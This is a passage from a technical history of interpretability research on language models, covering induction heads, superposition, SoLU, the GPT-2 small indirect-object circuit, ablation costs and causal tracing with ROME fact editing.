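Induction heads also show how the older tools could mislead. An attention map of the induction head would correctly highlight "fox", but a map of the previous-token head would not show why that head's output matters. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in the key barely affects the attention weights, so gradients could assign little importance to the earlier "blue" that made the match possible.

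*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) presented evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in transformers of every size, though the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

### The missing two-thirds

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. In GPT-3, that is roughly 116 billion of 175 billion. The attention-only analysis does not explain those weights, and it explains only some of the rest, because many heads in a full model read from or write to MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to its neurons, so researchers can't multiply through it as they can through attention once the attention patterns are held fixed, and they first have to find out what the neurons represent.

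Anthropic's team suspected that superposition made the neurons hard to interpret. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to test whether it can happen at all. Each network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list of numbers *h*, then tries to recover the features:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, giving more weight to more important features.

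Suppose that a network has two features but only one number in which to store them. It can use *W* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, so that one feature makes the number positive and the other makes it negative:

| Features present | Stored number | Before ReLU | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

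Recovery is perfect when only one feature is present and fails when both are, so whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features appear together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently, with values uniform between 0 and 1, sharing gives an average squared error of about 0.0008. Storing one feature and always guessing the average for the other gives 0.016, about 19 times as large. If both features are always present, sharing gives 0.33 and dropping one gives 0.083, so dropping one is better.

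A network trained to represent five features in two dimensions stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Someone auditing a model cannot tell from a stored value of 0.3 whether the first feature is weak and alone or strong and partly canceled by the second. The experiments showed that superposition occurs in small networks trained on artificial data, but the team wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

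### A transformer designed to be easier to read

Three months earlier, Anthropic had tried to make superposition less likely by changing the transformer itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that MLP neurons normally apply to their inputs with one they called SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax makes the neurons in a layer suppress one another. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature concentrated in one neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

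On its own, SoLU made the neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like standard ones 30% to 50% smaller. With a layer normalization step added after SoLU, models of every size performed like standard models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%.

To measure readability, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

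| Model | Standard neurons judged interpretable | SoLU neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers, 50 billion parameters | 33% | 42% |

The gain was smallest in the model closest in size to Anthropic's assistants. With 60 neurons per model, 42% and 33% are about 25 and 20 neurons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggested that the largest model's neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize.

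SoLU still let the team find patterns they had missed before. Some neurons in early layers joined pieces of words, and others distinguished the German "die" from the English "die". In middle layers, one neuron fired for numbers only when they counted people. Neurons in late layers helped to spell words out again. For example, one fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", the next piece of "stragglers".

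The normalization step that restored performance probably also brought back some superposition. It rescales the whole layer, so it can amplify the weak activations that SoLU has suppressed. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, far more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words. He knew what he was looking for, so his expectations may have influenced the sorting. The team later lost confidence in the interpretability scores as well, because a neuron's strongest activations may be a poor guide to its weaker ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already shown with BERT that top examples can be misleading.

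SoLU was the one interpretability proposal of the period that would have changed pretraining. OpenAI could not have added it to GPT-3 during fine-tuning without disrupting what the network had learned, and pretraining again would have cost far more than the fine-tuning did. Anthropic could have run RLHF on a SoLU model, since by June 2022 it had one with 50 billion parameters, almost the size of its largest assistant. Several people who worked on the assistant also co-wrote the SoLU article, but it reports no such experiment. An assistant built on that model would have had slightly more readable neurons at best, and the team warned that hidden features in SoLU models could give "a false sense" of complete understanding.

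Anthropic's later work kept the standard architecture and separated features after training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Superposition remained a problem for interpreting the weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference between features as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behavior in general rather than on one example. But neurons may have been more useful than they looked in 2022. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and uses them to trace circuits.

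### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In late 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues) described a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that nobody had simplified to make it easier to study. The model has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and about 124 million parameters. Most of the researchers worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They looked at sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. If the text says that Mary and John went to a store and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object.

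The team generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the correct name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 points. A difference of 3.56 points makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, which has no correct answer. They then ran the normal sentence again with one head's output replaced by its output from the other version. All other heads kept their original outputs, so the change could reach a chosen destination, such as the final scores, only by a direct route. If the lead fell sharply, that route mattered. Starting from the output, the team worked backward in this way and found 26 heads in seven classes:

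| Class | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about a name to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect that "John" has appeared before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
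| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the usual name movers are missing |

Together they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The induction heads have a different function here than in the two-layer models. They pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared, and the S-inhibition heads use this to redirect attention. In experiments that changed a name and its position separately, position had more than twice the effect.

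Surprisingly, when the team disabled all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Michel and colleagues had found in 2019 that models can lose many heads without harm, and this circuit showed one way that happens.

### Testing whether the circuit is the whole story

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with measurements as well as examples. Let *F(M)* be the average lead of the full model *M*, and *F(C)* the lead when every head outside the circuit *C* outputs only its average value over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit is faithful if the two are close:

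$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

Since the full model's lead was 3.56, the circuit achieved 87% of it. But a circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. If a model has two copies of the same machinery, either copy alone will give the right answer. The team therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to stay close after they lose the same set of heads *K*:

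$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

If the model has two copies of a component and the circuit includes only one, removing that copy would disable the circuit but not the model. The team could not test every set *K* of heads because there are too many. The circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, one head at a time, they found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09 points, nearly as large as the original lead. The circuit therefore misses something that the model uses.

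For comparison, the team built a simpler circuit with about half the heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its lead was within 0.1 points of the full model's, closer than the fuller circuit's. Testing only for faithfulness would therefore have favored the less complete explanation. The team also checked that every head in the fuller circuit was needed, though some accounted for as little as 1% of the lead.

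The team used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. Because the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, they repeated both names, inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The team conceded that someone could have found this weakness by trying out sentences.

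The account also does not explain the MLP layers. Disabling any one of them after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first destroyed the ability. In a preliminary test on the next larger GPT-2, a few heads again had most of the direct effect on the output, but some of them did not attend to either name. In a February 2023 summary of follow-up research, Olah noted that Wang and colleagues had analyzed the circuit only on a narrow range of text. Even so, the task remains a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small succeeds on some prompts and fails on others.

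### Sizes, dates and the reward model

GPT-3 is about 1,400 times as large as GPT-2 small, and Anthropic's largest assistant in 2022 was about 420 times as large.

| Work | Published | Largest model studied | InstructGPT on the API (January 2022) | First Claude (trained by summer 2022, released March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only framework | December 2021 | 2 layers, no MLPs | Five weeks before | Before training |
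| SoLU | June 2022 | 50 billion parameters | After | Around the end of training |
| Toy models of superposition | September 2022 | Toy networks | After | After training, before release |
| Indirect-object circuit | November 2022 | 124 million parameters | After | After training, before release |

People at OpenAI knew about the framework. The article thanks Jeff Wu for detailed feedback and Jan Leike, among others, for support, comments and conversations. But five weeks was too short to change a model OpenAI was about to ship.

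One part of the framework would have worked on a full-size reward model. Apart from normalization, the score is linear in the final residual stream, so it splits into one contribution from each head and MLP layer. An engineer at Anthropic could have run the preference model once on the false answer about presidential electors and once on the honest one, then listed the components that contributed most to the difference in score. The list would show which components affected the score directly but not what had influenced them, since dozens of earlier layers have already changed the residual stream that a late head reads.

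Path patching could have traced the influence further back, but it appeared only after Anthropic had trained the first Claude. It works best on pairs of texts that differ in a word or two, such as the false answer with "270" and the same answer with "538". Comparing the two scores would be enough to show whether the number matters. Path patching would also show which attention heads carried the effect, but in 2022 nobody had a method for using that knowledge to make better comparisons for labelers.

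## Training experiments on induction heads

Elhage and colleagues had worked out how induction heads continue a repeated pattern by reading the weights of a two-layer model, but nobody could read the weights of a large model in the same way. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic took a more indirect approach, published in March 2022. They followed 34 transformers through training and looked for changes that coincided with the formation of induction heads.

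"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. An assistant depends on this ability whenever it copies a format from the prompt or refers back to something the user said.

### An abrupt change early in training

A model with this ability should predict the 500th token of a passage better than the 50th, because it has more text to work with. The researchers used the difference between the two losses as their score:

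$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If that probability is 10% at token 50 and 15% at token 500, the losses are 2.30 and 1.90, and the score is about 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score was below 0.15 nats at first. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed almost constant. The large models went through this rise only 1% to 2% of the way through training. Olsson and colleagues called the rise a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. The phase change also produced a visible bump in the overall training loss.

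"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) tested when induction heads formed by giving each training checkpoint of a model a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated four times. At each token, an induction head should attend to whatever followed that token in the earlier repeats. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to those positions. Heads with high scores appeared during the same period of training in which in-context learning improved.

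The models' predictions changed as the mechanism would suggest. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "the Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Induction heads formed as in-context learning rose, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the rise. The model may first start combining heads from different layers at this point, which would also allow other mechanisms to form. The evidence was also coarser for the large models, with 14 or 15 training snapshots each, compared with 200 for each small model.

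The score ended up about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted tokens better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score does not measure.

### Changing the architecture and removing heads

One-layer transformers can't form induction heads, and their scores never rose much. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. They replaced each head's key with a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions, which they called a smeared key:

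$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own α, which sets how the current token's key is mixed with the previous token's key. At α = 0, the two keys have equal weight. In the text "blue fox ran, blue", half of the mixed key at "fox" then comes from "blue", so the head can attend from the second "blue" to "fox" without relying on another head.

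With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed how easily induction heads could form and the in-context learning score changed too. But it shows only that induction heads are sufficient for the rise in the score, and large models could still use other mechanisms.

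The strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations in the small models. For each one, the team ran the model and saved its attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head forced to use its saved weights. This removed the head's contribution to later outputs but kept its influence on where later heads attended.

In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the score came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the score, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better model. The increase probably occurs because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the earlier text. When it loses some of that knowledge, it relies more on the earlier text, and the gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500 widens.

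The results were similar in small models with MLP layers, but harder to interpret because removing a head can also disrupt MLP neurons that use its output. In a six-layer model, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others.

Redwood Research confirmed the basic mechanism in its own two-layer models, in a comment that Anthropic published with the paper. Its researchers replaced a head's attention weights with an idealized pattern and measured how much of the head's effect on the loss this preserved. For the previous-token head, the idealized pattern preserved 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches preserved about 65%, and matching on two tokens instead of one raised this to about 75%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained even in a two-layer model.

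### Induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads with more abstract functions in their largest model, which had 40 layers, because copying repeated text would not explain much of what people find useful about in-context learning. The copying score below runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much a head raises the probability of the token it attends to.

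| Behavior of the head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier text word for word | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Attends to the matching word in another language | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Finds earlier lines of the same category | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The team tested the third head on lines such as "July lion: 0", "June grape: 1", "green lizard: 2" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pair of categories, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it ignored the categories.

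The same three heads also copied random sequences, so they met the strict definition of an induction head. But the researchers had picked them as examples, and did not measure how much of the model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

### Six arguments, graded

The paper groups its evidence into six arguments and grades each one. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. A dash means the researchers gave no grade.

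| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and the score rise together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Some of the heads do abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
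| The known mechanism should help | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The fifth argument is that a head that searches earlier text for similar cases should do better when it has more text to search. This is good evidence that induction heads contribute something, but it doesn't show how much. The sixth is that models of every size went through the same phase change, so the simplest explanation is a shared mechanism. However, the researchers noted that larger models have more heads, so they could form other mechanisms during the phase change that together matter more than induction heads.

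For a laboratory with a product, only the last column mattered, and the one test that gave strong causal evidence was missing from it.

### How close this was to Anthropic's assistant

Olsson and colleagues took the large models in the study from the set in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021). The models were not built for interpretability, and Olsson and colleagues described them as "the basis for multiple projects at Anthropic". Bai and colleagues wrote that the language models behind their RLHF assistants had the same specifications as those in the 2021 paper.

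The assistants came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The induction-head study covered the six smallest, up to 13 billion. It left out the 52-billion-parameter model, which produced most of the responses that Anthropic's crowdworkers compared. Neither paper states that the two projects used the same saved weights, although this seems likely for the sizes they shared.

The two projects also had people in common. Catherine Olsson, who did most of the experiments on induction heads, also co-authored the assistant paper, which came out the following month.

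Anthropic had a strong reason to study in-context learning, because its own training process relied on it. To get more prompts for RLHF, Bai and colleagues showed a large language model about ten good requests written by people and had it write more in the same style. This produced 369,000 prompts, nearly three-quarters of the total. The other 137,000 came from conversations they had collected.

### What ablations would have cost

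Olsson and colleagues said they did not ablate heads in their large models partly because of the computation required. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each removal requires running a larger network. They estimated that the number of heads grows as *N*^0.33, where *N* is the number of parameters, and the computation for a full set of ablations as *N*^1.33. The number of heads grew faster than this in their own series. The 13-billion-parameter model had 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one and 50 times as many heads, so a full set would have taken about 50,000 times as much computation.

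The absolute cost is easy to estimate. Running a transformer takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the study used 10,000 passages of 512 tokens for each ablation:

$$\text{cost} = \text{heads} \times 2N \times \text{passages} \times 512$$

GPT-3 has 9,216 attention heads. Ablating one head takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and ablating every head in turn takes 1.65 × 10²², or about 190 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's RLHF run for InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days.

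| Model | Heads | Passages per ablation | Petaflop/s-days per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 13 billion parameters | 1,600 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, 52 billion parameters | about 4,100 | 10,000 | 25 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 9,216 | 10,000 | 190 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 9,216 | 100 | 1.9 |

(The figure for the 52-billion-parameter model assumes 64 layers with the same proportions as the 13-billion-parameter model.)

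Repeating the whole study on GPT-3 would have taken too much compute. Testing every head at 14 checkpoints would have required about 2,700 petaflop/s-days, nearly three-quarters of the compute used to pretrain the model. The researchers could still have tested a single finished model. With 100 passages, their estimates for each head would have been noisier, but they could have used them to choose a few dozen heads for a more careful test.

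A team interested only in induction heads could have used far less compute. Finding these heads requires running the model on ten short random sequences, which GPT-3 could process in a third of a second on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running the model on the full 10,000 passages with all the induction heads removed at once would have taken 0.02 petaflop/s-days.

Even the full set of ablations for Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model seems feasible, at 2.5 petaflop/s-days for the final checkpoint or about 34 for all 14 checkpoints. Convenience may have mattered more than total compute. The small-model ablations were short single-processor jobs, so the team could often run them on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

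### Later tests of the hypothesis

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two ways. Olsson and colleagues meant the fall in a model's loss from earlier to later tokens in a long passage. Many others mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model completes another. The 2022 paper discusses both meanings but measures the first, and later experiments showed that the choice of measure has a large effect on how important induction heads appear to be.

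Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had identified in 2023. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output *ā* on prompts for one task, such as naming capital cities. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average output:

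$$\text{function-vector score} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If restoring the head's usual output on the shuffled prompt raises the probability of the correct answer *y* from 5% to 30%, the head's score is 0.25.

Yin and Steinhardt ran ablations on 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads seemed to harm few-shot accuracy, as the 2022 hypothesis would predict, but induction heads also tend to have fairly high function-vector scores. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

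The loss difference between tokens 50 and 500 gave nearly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The 2022 study's finding therefore held for the quantity it measured, but that quantity was a poor guide to few-shot ability. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, so extrapolating from small models could mislead.

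Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and changed during training, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that learning induction might help a model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with little incentive to copy. They used ordinary text but excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that a model could predict by finding an earlier copy of the preceding token and repeating what followed it. They compared this 1-billion-parameter model with a normally trained one on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying.

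| Measure | Normal training | Copying left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy when no example contains the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The altered model, which had no incentive to copy, had no phase change, and its score for tokens 50 and 500 got worse during training. Yet it learned the tasks about as well as the normal model, and did better when neither model could copy the answer from an example. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, this control repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the altered model.

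This is strong evidence that few-shot learning does not need the phase change, but weaker evidence that induction heads play no part, because one strong head remained. The accuracies were also low, and the largest model in the study had only 2.8 billion parameters.

Other researchers have intervened directly in the formation of induction heads. According to Şahin and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2024) held parts of a small network's computation fixed during training to see which components of an induction head drive the phase change. Wang and Murfet (2026) were able to speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model by giving some training tokens more weight than others.

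Even the narrower link between induction heads and copying varies from model to model. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports removing the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models. The effect on a copying task was significant in three models and weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth had an equal or larger effect. But removing one head is a limited test, because other induction heads could do the same work.

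### What an RLHF team could have done with the finding

The phase change is over long before RLHF begins, so a team that starts from a pretrained model can't influence it. Pretraining teams could have, but in 2022 they had no reason to, because induction heads formed without any help and no one had shown that changing when they formed made a better assistant.

The finding about induction heads concerns a general ability, whereas RLHF trains a model on human preferences. An induction head copies a false statement from the prompt as readily as a true one. Induction heads may have helped InstructGPT repeat the user's words when it answered a question about eating socks. Removing them might have changed the answer, but it would also have damaged the model's ability to quote a document or keep a name consistent.

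The most practical use would have been to check for the kind of damage that plain PPO did to benchmark results. An engineer could have measured prefix-matching scores at every checkpoint, with almost no extra compute, to see whether fine-tuning was weakening the heads. But few-shot benchmarks test few-shot learning directly, and Bai and colleagues used them to find that RLHF left few-shot performance unchanged in their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The later results also suggest that head scores would have been a poor substitute, since a model of that size could keep its induction heads and still lose much of its few-shot ability.

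Olsson and colleagues saw a different implication for safety, that in-context learning can change a model's behavior during use and so make it harder to predict what the model will do after a long prompt. This was a good reason to test assistants on long conversations as well as single questions, which a team could have done without knowing which heads were responsible for in-context learning.

The method was more useful to an RLHF team than the result. An engineer could have replaced the loss with a reward model's score and looked for the heads that made the model prefer a bad response to a good one. If OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model had about 1,000 heads, removing each in turn and scoring 100 pairs of 1,000-token responses each time would have taken about 0.03 petaflop/s-days. Researchers had been removing heads one at a time since 2019, so OpenAI could have done this before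 it released InstructGPT. It would have had a ranking of heads within hours, but, as with path patching, it would have had no method for using that ranking to produce better comparisons.

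## Causal experiments inside full-size language models

Wang and colleagues found the circuit in GPT-2 small using path patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. Researchers had been doing experiments of this kind in pretrained language models since 2020. By late 2022 they were also rewriting thousands of facts in a model's weights, whereas most earlier tools offered no way to change the model.

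### Tracing gender bias through GPT-2

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, which is the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated GPT-2's neurons and attention heads as mediators between the prompt and the next word.

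After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The team used the ratio of the two, *y* = 0.14, as its measure of bias. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. For a mediator *z*, such as a group of neurons, the three effects are:

$$\text{total} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\,z_{\text{nurse}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\,z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

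The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers leave "nurse" in the prompt but give the neurons the values they would have had with "man". If that raised the ratio to 1.4 (an invented number), the indirect effect would be 9. To measure the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but hold the neurons at their "nurse" values. A ratio of 11.84 would give a direct effect of about 84. The two effects need not add up to the total in a neural network, although they roughly did for GPT-2's attention heads.

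A small part of the network accounted for most of the bias. In GPT-2 small, changing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of all 144. The results for BERT and similar models were less consistent.

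Neurons also had to be tested in groups, because testing them one at a time would have missed nearly all of the bias. When Vig and colleagues changed GPT-2 small's neurons individually, the indirect effects added up to 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3.

### Key-value memories and knowledge neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read the MLP layers that Elhage and colleagues later left out of their attention-only models. Each neuron has a key **k**, the pattern it responds to, and a value **v**, the vector it writes to the residual stream:

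$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The function *f* sets negative numbers to zero, so a neuron writes its value only when the input matches its key. (These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention heads.)

The team sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, and graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 text fragments that most activated each one. They found at least one pattern for every neuron. In lower layers the fragments often shared a last word, while in upper layers they were more likely to share a subject, such as television shows. This is weak evidence on its own, given the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues later found in BERT.

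Geva and colleagues also tested the values. They multiplied each value by the output matrix, as in the logit lens, and checked whether its top-ranked token was the word that followed the example that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers and matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. Predictions usually came from many neurons together. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it.

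The title of a 2025 paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, supports this view. Other researchers used MLP values to lower toxicity.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT-base. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and applied integrated gradients to the neurons instead of the input words. They kept the neurons that scored high on most wordings of a fact. The method took 13 seconds per fact and left about four neurons for each, mostly in the top layers.

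Setting these four neurons in BERT to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen for their high activation alone had almost no effect. But most of the probability remained after the four neurons were zeroed, so they could not be the only place the fact was stored.

Dai and colleagues then tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction 34.4% of the time, but never when they edited random neurons. They also tried to erase whole categories of personal information by setting the values of 20 neurons to zero. When they targeted places of birth, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts, rose by 107% for that category and by 1% for other relations. When they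 targeted places of work, the increases were 141% and 10%.

### Causal tracing

In February 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, combined mediation analysis with the key-value view. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. To find where it recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they ran it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its activations.
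2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of the restored vector *h* is the amount of probability it brings back:

$$\text{indirect effect}(h) = P_{\text{restored } h}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

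Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the information matters.

Across 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, raised it by an average of 8.7 points. Vectors just before the prediction also mattered, as expected, but the effect at the subject was a new finding. Restoring the outputs of ten neighboring MLP layers at the last subject token recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring the output of only one MLP layer had almost no effect, which suggests that the information builds up over several layers.

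Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers look up facts once the model has read the subject's full name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. They saw similar patterns in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

### Rewriting a fact

To test this account, the team developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the output matrix *W* of one MLP layer. ROME treats *W* as a table that returns a value for each key. A key is the full list of the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token.

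Suppose that the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first averages the layer's activations over 50 texts that end with "Space Needle" to get the key *k\**. It then searches for an output vector *v\** that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. Finally it changes the matrix so that *k\** returns *v\**:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

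The matrix *C* summarizes which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia, and steers the change away from them.

A two-number example shows the effect. Let *W* return every key unchanged, and let *C* be the identity matrix. To make the key (1, 0) return (3, 1), ROME computes Λ = (2, 1), and the new matrix is:

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

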